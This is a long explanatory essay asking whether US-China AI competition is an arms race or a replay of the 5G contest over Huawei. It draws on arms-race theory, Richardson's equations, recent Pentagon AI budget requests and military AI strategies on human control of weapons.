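# Is AI competition between states an arms race, and is it like the contest over 5G?

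## What do people mean when they call AI competition an arms race or the next 5G?

States are competing over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based. Governments fund research, buy AI for their armed forces, restrict exports of the advanced chips that AI runs on, and help their own firms sell abroad. Politicians and executives usually compare this rivalry to an older one. Most often they call it an arms race, like the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War or the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. For example, Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, said that his country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip that Brookings, a Washington think tank, played to open a discussion of the subject. A newer comparison is with the contest over 5G,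 the fifth generation of mobile networks, in which the US government tried to keep other countries from buying equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

The choice of comparison matters because each implies a different policy. People who see an arms race will want to build faster than the rival or negotiate limits, while those who see another 5G will want American systems in use abroad before Chinese ones.

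### Four claims inside the word "race"

People who speak of an AI race may be making any of four claims, and they often make several at once.

One claim is that AI competition is an arms race in the strict sense, an abnormally fast military build-up by two or more rival states, each driven by the other's. This can happen even between states that only want to be safe, because of what political scientists call the security dilemma. Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Suppose one country gives its air defenses software that spots incoming aircraft sooner. Its neighbor cannot be sure that the software will be used only for defense, so it buys something similar, and the first country responds by buying more. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses Jervis's definition and adds a caution from the political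 scientist Charles Glaser. Making a rival less secure is not always bad for the state that does it, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can leave both sides with the same military balance and less money, or with a more dangerous kind of war. Scharre thinks the security dilemma describes military AI better than "arms race" does, because states can fall into it without runaway spending.

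Another claim is that states are racing to be the first to reach a particular capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the belief behind such proposals, which is that AGI might quickly improve itself far beyond human ability, and the state that owned it could then dominate all others. Two countries could run this race through private laboratories without building any weapons, and they could also have a conventional arms race without any interest in AGI.

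Others mean a competition for market share. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined winning to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the phrase in American politics. The AI stack is the set of layers needed to provide AI, from chips at the bottom, through the data centers and cloud services that make their processing power available, to the models and then the applications people use. Definitions of the stack vary. CSIS's *An "America First" Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, also includes subsea cables, wireless networks and satellite broadband.

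Competition for market share has no finish line, and it is not obvious that states are the competitors. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge University, argues that a handful of American and Chinese firms are in a nearly zero-sum fight for customers, and that observers wrongly project this fight onto the firms' countries. James Lewis, a fellow at CEPA, a think tank on European policy, also rejects the arms race label but disagrees about who is competing. He considers revenue and market share the best available measures of success for firms, and national income and market share the best available measures for nations.

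The remaining claim is about rules. In a post that Transformer reproduces, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wrote that the danger to AI safety lies in "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products work together or meet a common requirement. For example, a phone from one company connects to a network from another because engineers at both followed the same specification. Officials often use "standard" more loosely, to mean laws, ethical norms or whatever product most people end up using.

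These claims need different evidence. A jump in the Pentagon's AI budget is evidence about military build-up, but it helps very little in predicting who will reach AGI first. A Chinese model that becomes popular with programmers in Nairobi has succeeded in the market, but its popularity may not be evidence of anything else.

The claims are easy to confuse because AI is a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for one that people use across most of the economy rather than for a single task. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than a missile or a tank. A general-purpose technology affects military power indirectly, through economic growth. Scharre gives the example of industrialization. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7 percent in Russia, which industrialized late, and the richer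 economies could afford stronger forces. On this view, a country could gain more military power in the long run from using AI in its factories and hospitals than from using it in its weapons.

Government strategies mix the claims too. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, summarize a study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. The drafters occasionally portrayed AI as a weapon but more often as a key technology for the whole society, and they combined security aims with economic ones and a wish for status. Schmid and her colleagues propose the term "geopolitical innovation race", in which states compete for technological supremacy while their firms and researchers still cooperate across borders. This term is probably more accurate than "arms race". Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*,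 instead counts two races, one among a few companies and one between two superpowers.

### How a warning became a slogan

According to Lewis, the phrase "arms race" became prominent in the late 19th century, when Britain and its European rivals were competing to build warships. It returned with German rearmament in the 1930s and with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. Some critics came to use it to condemn mindless competition that wasted money and put everyone at risk.

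AI researchers took up the phrase "arms race" in that critical sense in July 2015, when they announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at the opening of a major AI conference. GBH (2015), a Boston broadcaster, reported that the idea came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The letter covered only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The signatories argued that if any major power pushed ahead with these weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so the signatories expected them to become cheap enough to reach terrorists and warlords. They wanted to prevent such a race from starting by banning offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

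Two events in 2017 widened its meaning. In July China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition", spoke of building a first-mover advantage, and set the goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030. The plan gives some support to all four claims, since it covers national defense, scientific breakthroughs, industry and technical standards. But most of it concerns economic and social development, and the State Council acknowledged that China trailed developed countries in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

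Six weeks later Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, told students that whoever leads in AI would rule the world. Meyer (2017) reported the remark in *Fortune*, under the title *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, and people writing about AI competition have quoted it ever since. Putin also said that a monopoly would be undesirable and offered to share Russian know-how, according to the Associated Press's *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence will be the ruler* (2017). The American state broadcaster VOA (2017) nevertheless began its report by referring to a "digital arms race between the United States and Russia".

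People in Washington soon began using the language of a race to ask for money. Michael Griffin, an under secretary of defense, called for more AI investment in 2018 while conceding that an AI arms race had not yet begun. Companies made the same case more forcefully. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public funds to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI held a $249 million Pentagon deal, took out a newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Donald Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". These commercial interests are a reason to look for other evidence, though they don't make the claims false, and Transformer's reporter allows that some of these people believe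 what they say.

Critics began to object to the label in 2019. After Michael Kratsios, then a technology adviser to Trump, used the arms race framing in a newspaper article, Justin Sherman, a fellow at the think tank New America, responded in Nextgov with *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019). He argued that the American and Chinese AI industries depended on each other through investment, manufacturing and shared research, and that people in both countries would benefit from advances such as better cancer prediction. In December, after the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a debate that the United States was potentially losing "the AI arms race to China", Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* what anyone was racing toward. They pointed out that machine learning is a toolbox of many methods, and that it is unclear what "winning" it would mean.

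Neither side in this dispute denied the rivalry. Sherman wanted stronger action against Chinese theft of intellectual property, and Pascal and Hwang thought it was worth spending money to keep the United States ahead in military AI. Some of Pascal and Hwang's reasoning is now dated. Three years before ChatGPT, they expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to warfare for the foreseeable future. Their question about the finish line has held up better, partly because American officials have since given incompatible answers. Some say it is AGI, and others say it is the worldwide spread of American products.

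The phrase, already used as a warning and an appeal for funds, also came to be used as an argument against regulation. Announcing a 2025 hearing on AI, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes this kind of talk as a political tool that weakens rules at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle.

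Those who use the phrase as a warning now fall into two easily confused camps. Scharre, Lewis and the critics of 2019 think the label is wrong. Ferguson, like the signatories of 2015, uses it because he thinks the danger is real, and he describes the present races as "barely controlled". Rendall and colleagues are somewhere in between, as they intensely fear a race to AGI but judge that China does not yet appear determined to pursue one.

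### "Winning the Race"

The fullest official statement of the race idea is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), headed "Winning the Race". Kratsios, by then Trump's science adviser, signed it with Sacks and Marco Rubio. They open by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI and cite the space race as the precedent.

All four claims appear within a few pages of the plan. Its signatories write that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI, and that America must have the most powerful systems in the world, export the full stack (which they define as hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American alliance, and counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that write rules. These claims are linked by the signatories' prediction, near the start, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards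 and gain broad economic and military benefits. Trump put the same thought more briefly in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The plan contains little evidence that market share leads to control over the rules, or that this control then leads to wealth and military strength.

### The comparison with 5G

The theory comes in large part from recent experience. Balbontin recounts in *Backfire* (2025) that the first Trump administration tried to limit sales of Huawei's telecom equipment, in the United States and in other countries, on cybersecurity grounds. Kratsios, who had to do some of the persuading, later said he had spent "far too much time" trying to convince technology ministers in other countries to "rip and replace Huawei", according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks. Officials conclude that the United States should get its AI into foreign markets first.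 The White House argues in the 2025 plan that if the United States does not meet foreign demand, other countries will turn to its rivals, and American allies may end up dependent on an adversary's technology. This is the reason for a government program to promote AI exports. The worry is about lock-in, which is a buyer's dependence on a supplier because switching would cost too much. It has little to do with weapons, so a person could fully accept the 5G comparison and still reject the arms race one.

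### How to test an analogy

Lewis complains that discussions of AI tend to start with the technology and jump to the conclusion that it increases power, skipping the many steps in between. The remedy is to write down the steps and check each one.

When people call AI competition an arms race, they mean roughly that one state expands its military use of AI, and a rival notices, feels less safe and responds with a larger build-up than it would otherwise have chosen. The first state responds in turn, and the exchange either makes war more likely or leads both sides to spend heavily for no gain. Calling it the next 5G means that a country buys AI from a foreign supplier and then finds it too expensive to switch. The supplier's government uses that dependence to spy, apply pressure or shape technical standards, and later competitors cannot win the customer back.

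Each step can be true or false independently of the others. Rivals might watch each other closely without raising their military spending by much. A country might run Chinese models in half its offices and still be able to replace them within a month. If one step is false, a policy that depends on it loses its justification, even if the rest of the comparison is sound.

The comparison may also be self-fulfilling. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), whose contributors include the historian of war Lawrence Freedman, warns that governments that expect a race narrow their own choices until they are in one. The date of the evidence therefore matters, since a link that was missing in 2019 may exist in 2026 because officials acted as if it already did.

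## Does military AI build-up meet the definition of an arms race?

Whether the military AI build-up counts as an arms race depends partly on the definition used. Two definitions have been especially influential, and only one of them depends on how much states spend.

The older definition comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, whose *Arms Races* (1958) describes an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states" or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. To be competitive, each state has to set its forces by reference to the other's. The United States enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s without much regard to what any other power was doing, so Huntington did not count that as a race. He also thought it a fallacy to speak of a "general" arms race among many powers, since such build-ups were either coincidences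 or several two-state rivalries added together. By his definition, there can be no global AI arms race, though the United States and China could be in one arms race and India and Pakistan in another.

Huntington distinguished quantitative races from qualitative ones. In a quantitative race, states acquire more of what they already have, as France and Germany did with soldiers between 1871 and 1914. In a qualitative race, they replace it with something new, as the French and British navies did when they switched from sail to steam in the 1850s and then from wood to iron. Most races involve some of both. He compared quantitative races to a marathon, in which a state that falls well behind seldom recovers, and qualitative races to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. For example, France had a much smaller navy than Britain but matched or led it in ironclads from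 1860 to 1865. British shipyards had outbuilt France by 1866.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, sought a measurable definition of an arms race. As Scharre describes it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Wallace's definition requires rivals with roughly comparable capabilities and heavily interdependent foreign and defense policies. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of the rivalry rather than domestic pressures. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent.

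Wallace scored each pair of states by fitting a smooth curve to each one's spending and multiplying the two growth rates. A pair scores 144 if both states' spending grows at 12 percent, but zero if one state's spending grows at 24 percent and the other's stays flat. He used these scores to study which disputes ended in war. In *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong) About Arms Races and War*, Diehl calls this work severely flawed. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, so 10 percent is only a rough guide.

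### Why some build-ups stop and others run away

Growth rates alone do not explain why one build-up levels off and another keeps accelerating. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to capture the difference in two equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

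dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the levels of arms of countries A and B, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, so a nervous country has a large k. The term −ax represents what Richardson called fatigue, meaning that the more arms A already has, the harder it is to keep adding them. The constant g, for grievance, covers every reason A has to arm that does not depend on B's arsenal, such as a territorial claim. For country B, the letters l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

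Suppose that a and b are 0.2, k and l are 0.1, g and h are 5, and both countries start with nothing. At first each adds 5 units a year. Once both have 25 units, reaction adds 2.5 a year, fatigue subtracts 5 and grievance adds 5, so each arsenal grows by 2.5. At 50 units the sum is 5 − 10 + 5 = 0, and the build-up stops. If neither country reacted to the other, each would stop at 25, so the rivalry accounts for half of each final arsenal.

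If both countries become more nervous, so that k and l rise to 0.3, the arsenals never stop growing. At 50 units each, reaction adds 15 a year, grievance adds 5 and fatigue subtracts 10, so each arsenal grows by 10. At 100 units each, it grows by 15. In general, the build-up settles when kl is smaller than ab (0.01 against 0.04 in the earlier case) and grows without limit when kl is larger (0.09 against 0.04 in this one).

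| Years from the start | Arms of each country, k = l = 0.1 | Arms of each country, k = l = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 86 |
| 20 | 43 | 319 |
| 30 | 48 | 954 |

This is a problem for Wallace's test. If x and y stand for annual military spending, both build-ups look like arms races early on. When each country is at 10 units, spending is growing at 40 percent a year in the build-up that will level off and at 60 percent in the one that won't. By 40 units, the rates have fallen to 2.5 percent and 22.5 percent. One or two years of fast growth are therefore not enough to tell which kind of build-up is under way. Richardson saw this, according to Diehl, and thought the dangerous races were those that were speeding up, but later researchers have mostly measured speed rather than acceleration.

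A worse problem with the model is that different causes can produce the same curve. Smith points out that spending on both sides can grow exponentially because of internal processes, such as the influence of a military-industrial complex, or because both countries are responding to a third. Economists who tried to estimate k and l from historical budgets found little evidence of stable values. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson himself claimed only that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are useful for AI mainly because they identify the quantity that matters, which is how strongly each state responds to the other.

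### What a share of the budget can prove

The best-known argument that military AI is not an arms race is that the US spends far too little on it. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. He still held this view in October 2025, when he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI took up roughly 1 percent of the defense budget. He called the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the winner would be the military best able to use the technology.

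But 0.7 percent is AI's share of spending, while Wallace's test concerns the growth of total spending. The share is small enough that AI could not have turned an ordinary budget into an arms race budget in 2020. If everything else had grown by 5 percent, AI spending would have had to rise about eightfold in a year to bring total growth to 10 percent. However, the share does not show how fast AI spending was growing, since a small item can double every year and remain small for some time. It also does not rule out an arms race in ships and missiles in which AI played a minor part.

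If a defense budget rises by 12 percent, that is some evidence of an arms race, but the money may have gone to submarines rather than AI. Showing that AI is driving an arms race in Wallace's sense would require both abnormally fast growth in total defense spending and enough AI spending to explain much of that growth. Scharre's figure for AI spending was good evidence against this in 2020, but only for as long as the figure stayed small.

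### The American numbers now

The Pentagon has since proposed spending a much larger share of its budget on AI. In the spring of 2026 the department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, an increase of about 42 percent (Department of War, *Budget Overview*, 2026). The request includes $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy (Department of War, *Mandatory Budget Overview*, 2026): $53.6 billion for drones, $46 billion for government-owned AI computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for classified work on "AI-enabled deterrence" and $500 million for demonstration projects. That is about 7 percent of the request, ten times the share that Scharre cited.

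The *Budget Overview* gives no matching total for fiscal 2026, so the growth can only be traced through individual items. The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group (DAWG) received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), and the request for 2027 is $54.6 billion, an increase of more than 24,000 percent. Nearly all of this appears to be the same money as the $53.6 billion for drones, so adding the two would count it twice. The AI infrastructure program includes $4.2 billion for procurement, on a budget line that had no funding in the previous two years, according to Defence Blog, a military news site.

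It is unclear how much of the $102.5 billion is for AI. Of the drone money, $16.9 billion would go mainly to buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion to defending against drones, $13.5 billion to logistics and $4.3 billion to personnel, exercises and support. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and interfaces that let machines operate together. Adding that to the three AI items gives $53.4 billion, or just under 4 percent of the request. This narrower count probably leaves out a lot, because it excludes AI in aircraft, intelligence and cyber programs, as well as a further $20.6 billion that the Department of War wants for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. However, a drone that a soldier steers by hand may contain very little AI, and the budget categories do not separate such drones from the rest.

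The money would also be spent over several years. The Department of War describes its drone plan as a multi-year investment, and MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports the same about the $46 billion for infrastructure. Wallace's test uses annual spending, which would be well below the headline figures.

More important, Congress may not provide the money. The whole $102.5 billion is in a $350 billion part of the request that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget legislation by simple majority. The remaining $1.1 trillion would go through the ordinary appropriations process. The House Appropriations Committee approved its defense bill 34 to 27 in June, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). By August three of the four defense committees had kept to the $1.1 trillion, according to Defense One's *How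 Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026), but none had taken up the $350 billion, and members were discussing a smaller package.

Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the package would most likely have to wait until after the November election (*Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*). The Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress object to the Pentagon's reliance on this kind of funding. A stopgap budget would not help either. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* explains that it would cover only programs that had ordinary appropriations the year before, and the new AI infrastructure had none.

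So growth in American military spending could be enormous or unremarkable, depending on what Congress does and which figures one compares. Congress provided $858.9 billion in ordinary appropriations for fiscal 2026, according to Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026). The Pentagon's figure of 42 percent growth implies a larger 2026 total, about $1.02 trillion, presumably because it includes money from the 2025 reconciliation law.

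| Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2026 | Growth before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Full request, $1.45 trillion | All funding, about $1.02 trillion | 42% |
| Ordinary request, $1.1 trillion | Ordinary appropriations, $858.9 billion | 28% |
| Ordinary request, $1.1 trillion | All funding, about $1.02 trillion | 8% |

The last row shows what happens if Congress grants the ordinary request in full and passes no new reconciliation money. After inflation, 8 percent would not be far above the rate Wallace considered normal.

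In the full 2027 request, the section for AI and autonomy accounts for about 10 of the 42 percentage points of growth, or about 5 on the narrower count. In 2020, AI spending was much too small to push the Pentagon past Wallace's threshold. If Congress funded the full request and the Pentagon spent the money within the year, spending on AI and autonomy would nearly do so on its own. Scharre's spending argument therefore no longer settles the question, although most of the growth would still come from other spending, including on munitions, ships, fighter aircraft and critical minerals.

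### The missing Chinese half

An arms race needs two participants, and there is much less evidence on China. The Chinese government announces a total defense budget each year but publishes no figure for military AI. It announced increases of 7.2 percent in that budget in 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for an arms race.

Foreign analysts generally believe that China spends more on its military than it officially reports. This need not distort Wallace's test, because a budget that omits the same proportion every year still gives the right growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong only if the hidden spending were growing faster than the rest, and spending on AI may well be hidden. An outsider would have to estimate Chinese spending on military AI from procurement notices, many of them secret, and decide how to count work by civilian companies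 and universities. The estimate would probably be too rough to show changes from year to year, and without annual figures for both countries nobody can estimate how strongly each responds to the other.

### Applying the tests

The United States and China meet the first of Wallace's criteria fairly easily. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre accepts that they arguably have roughly comparable capabilities and interdependent defense policies.

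U.S. and Chinese military budgets do not pass the test of simultaneous, abnormal growth. The U.S. budget might grow by more than 10 percent in fiscal 2027, but China's official budget has not been growing that fast. Because Wallace multiplies the two growth rates, his method can produce a high score even when only one state is racing. A 42 percent rise on one side and a 7 percent rise on the other would score about 300, three times as much as two states each growing at 10 percent. He also smooths growth over several years, which would reduce the effect of a single jump and is a good reason not to declare an arms race based on one budget request.

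The hardest criterion to check is what caused the growth. In earlier races, governments often stated the cause openly. Huntington quotes the preamble to the German army bill of 1880, which justified adding 25,000 men by citing "far-reaching military reforms" outside Germany. The American documents of 2026 are much vaguer. The Department of War says that its AI demonstration projects will help it "stay ahead of our adversaries", and it attributes its drone purchases to lessons from recent conflicts. Some of the munitions money would replace interceptors that American forces fired during the previous year. The department also promises that its investments will create hundreds of thousands of jobs. Huntington listed aid to industry and the relief of unemployment among the reasons for arming that are unrelated to an arms race, and Wallace also excluded domestic causes.

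China may still figure in American calculations despite this evidence. The Pentagon says it is seeking military dominance "for decades to come", and a country can only dominate by having more than somebody else. Huntington suspected that states that describe their aims in absolute terms often have a relative aim, which they hide from their rivals or from themselves. But the evidence does not support attributing the whole 42 percent to a race with China, and how much of it is a response to China remains unknown.

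On present evidence, the military AI build-up does not meet Wallace's definition of an arms race, though the American side may be approaching it. Huntington's definition is easier to meet because it has no threshold. Both countries are bringing new technology into their forces, and each regards the other as its main competitor. But the definition also requires each to set its pace by the other's, and there is no proof of that.

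### Is spending the wrong thing to measure?

Someone who believes there is an AI arms race could reply that a test designed for battleships and missiles was bound to miss it. Some versions of this reply are better than others.

One difficulty with applying the definition is that nobody can count software. James Lewis of CEPA observes that in earlier arms races one could see who was ahead by counting battleships, missiles or bombs, whereas the available statistics on AI will support almost any story. This also makes it harder for states to race, since according to Huntington, two governments can match each other's forces only if they know roughly what those forces are. But bad information does not always slow them down. In 1914 the Germans believed that the French army had 121,000 more men than theirs, while the French believed that the German army was larger by 134,000. Five years earlier,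 Britain had built four extra battleships because it wrongly suspected Germany of secretly exceeding its announced program. Similar mistakes could drive an AI race. Showing this would still require evidence that officials made decisions because of what they believed about the rival. Some of those decisions produce things that analysts can count, including chips, data centers and drones.

Another version is that defense budgets miss most AI investment, which is private. If a company has already spent billions of dollars training a model, its government can gain a great deal of military capability by buying access for a tiny fraction of that cost. Smith makes the related point, about arms race research in general, that spending measures a military's inputs rather than its outputs. This is a good reason not to infer weakness from a small AI budget, but it does not make private investment a form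 of armament. As Scharre argues, including the private money would raise the total but make the word "arms" less accurate, because most of that money has nothing to do with weapons. Huntington discussed a similar case from the 17th century, when states competed to accumulate money that they could later convert into armies. He thought this was in some respects the equivalent of an arms race, but he did not count it as one because an arms race requires forces that already exist.

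The boundary between private and military spending can also change. Part of the $46 billion for infrastructure would replace scattered purchases of computing hardware with a government-owned system. Some of the apparent growth in military AI may therefore reflect a change in how the Pentagon buys computing power, and its capabilities may grow less than its spending.

Huntington himself gave the most serious version, arguing that a qualitative race does not normally raise military budgets because states pay for new weapons by giving up old ones. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. It fell again, from £35.5 million to £32.2 million, in the years around the launch of the *Dreadnought*, the battleship that made every earlier one obsolete. The economist Christopher Green likewise warns in *Economics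 of the Arms Race* that spending figures do not reflect qualitative changes in weapons. If AI affects military budgets as ironclads did, two countries could race intensely without their budgets rising, and Wallace's test would not detect the race.

This objection is right that flat spending doesn't prove there is no race. But armed forces are always replacing old equipment with new, and if every replacement counted, every modern military would be in an arms race all the time. A qualitative race differs from routine modernization because each side's timing depends on the other's. The French launched their first ironclad in November 1859, and the British launched theirs in December 1860. When the British learned in February 1861 that France had started ten more, they responded with a program of nine. Showing that military AI is a race of this kind would require evidence of a similar sequence,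 in which a Chinese deployment leads the United States to deploy sooner, or the reverse.

Huntington allowed one exception, that costs do rise when a state tries to keep both its old weapons and the new ones. The 2027 request is closer to that exception than to the British navy of the 1860s. Alongside the drones and data centers, the Department of War is requesting 85 F-35 fighters, up from 47 the year before, and 18 new warships and other vessels for the main battle fleet.

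## How do military AI strategies drive escalation?

Governments publish military strategies partly to explain why they are arming. If American and Chinese planners time their moves in response to each other, as the French and British navies did with ironclads, they may admit it in these documents.

A military AI strategy may alarm a rival and so add to the arms build-up. It may also produce forces that make a crisis more likely to escalate, so that a dispute turns violent or a war spreads without any leader having chosen it. The second danger can exist without the first, because an army that hands decisions to software to protect its budget is no safer in a crisis than one that does so because it fears a rival.

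### From "reliable" to "speed wins"

In its 2018 AI strategy, the Pentagon named China and Russia as rivals whose military investments in AI threatened to erode American advantages. It wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, but it also promised a "human-centered" approach and, as *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes, systems that would be "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure". Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered a new testing framework in 2021. She later approved a revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense policy usually called Directive 3000.09. Under this policy, people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

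Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, changed the emphasis in a January 9 AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026). He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. One project would develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it. The public text contains nothing about human control of weapons, although Directive 3000.09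 still applied.

Five months later, Donald Trump restored some of the older language in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, holds commanders accountable for its use and orders agencies to draw up standard testing methods. But it also tells agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment and gives Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as putting speed ahead of governance, reversing the earlier priority. A week after Trump signed it, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth, worried that a hurried revision of the directive would shorten testing or limit human judgment over the use of force. American policy has therefore moved toward speed without dropping reliability, and the revised directive will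 matter more than the language of either memo.

Chinese military writers describe "intelligentized" warfare as the stage after mechanization, which brought tanks and aircraft, and "informatization", which connected them through sensors and networks. In the new stage, AI would speed up command itself. In its 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and admitted that its forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, some Chinese scholars anticipate a battlefield "singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for humans to make the decisions. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar".

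China's clearest statement on human control and testing is a 2021 position paper in which the government urged all countries to keep weapons under human control, make military AI more reliable and refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. That was a diplomatic document, and China's armed forces have published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Outsiders cannot tell how much testing Chinese systems get. The US National Security Commission on AI predicted that China and Russia would probably test less rigorously than the United States, but this was a rival's forecast.

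NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, resembles the American one of 2018. The allies expect AI to make the threats they face faster, and they commit to human responsibility, testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch it off. Russia's 2019 national AI strategy is mostly civilian. Russia's military priorities are easier to see in what it has built during the war in Ukraine.

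### Do the strategies answer one another?

American officials have cited their rivals' automation for at least a decade, though often as a hypothetical. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines made decisions faster than people, even if they made them badly. In NSPM-11, Trump complained that competitors had kept deploying autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he didn't name a country or a system.

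The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which has not been made public, may be a more specific case. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that the doctrine provides for future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A summary of the Western coverage by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), added that the speed of future war and adversaries' success with AI might require fully autonomous systems. If that is accurate, American planners have given a rival's progress as a reason to reduce human control. However, Sputnik is an unreliable source on this subject, and even its version describes only a possible future requirement.

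The Chinese evidence is no more specific. In its 2019 white paper, China accused the United States by name of intensifying competition among major countries, but the complaint was about nuclear, space, cyber and missile defense forces. Chinese analysts do follow American AI policy. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of NSPM-11, appeared within three weeks after the memorandum was signed. States in an arms race must watch their rivals, but watching doesn't show that anyone has bought a weapon in response.

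Russia and Ukraine provide a much better documented case of one country building a military system in response to another's. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes Delta, Ukrainian software that combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors into one picture of the battlefield. Russian military theorists identified Delta by name as a Ukrainian advantage, and Russia then began building an equivalent called Svod. Because the two countries are at war, this is not an arms race in the peacetime sense. Nobody has published a comparable case involving Chinese and American AI deployments.

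Domestic causes could also explain much of the build-up. Hegseth attributed the race to the "accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector, and his memo names no foreign country. He also gave commanders a financial reason to adopt AI, since the Pentagon will review funding for exercises that do not make meaningful use of it. The services have their own ambitions. According to CSIS, the Army, Navy and Air Force are each building a version of the network that was supposed to connect them, and every drone manufacturer sells control software for its own drones.

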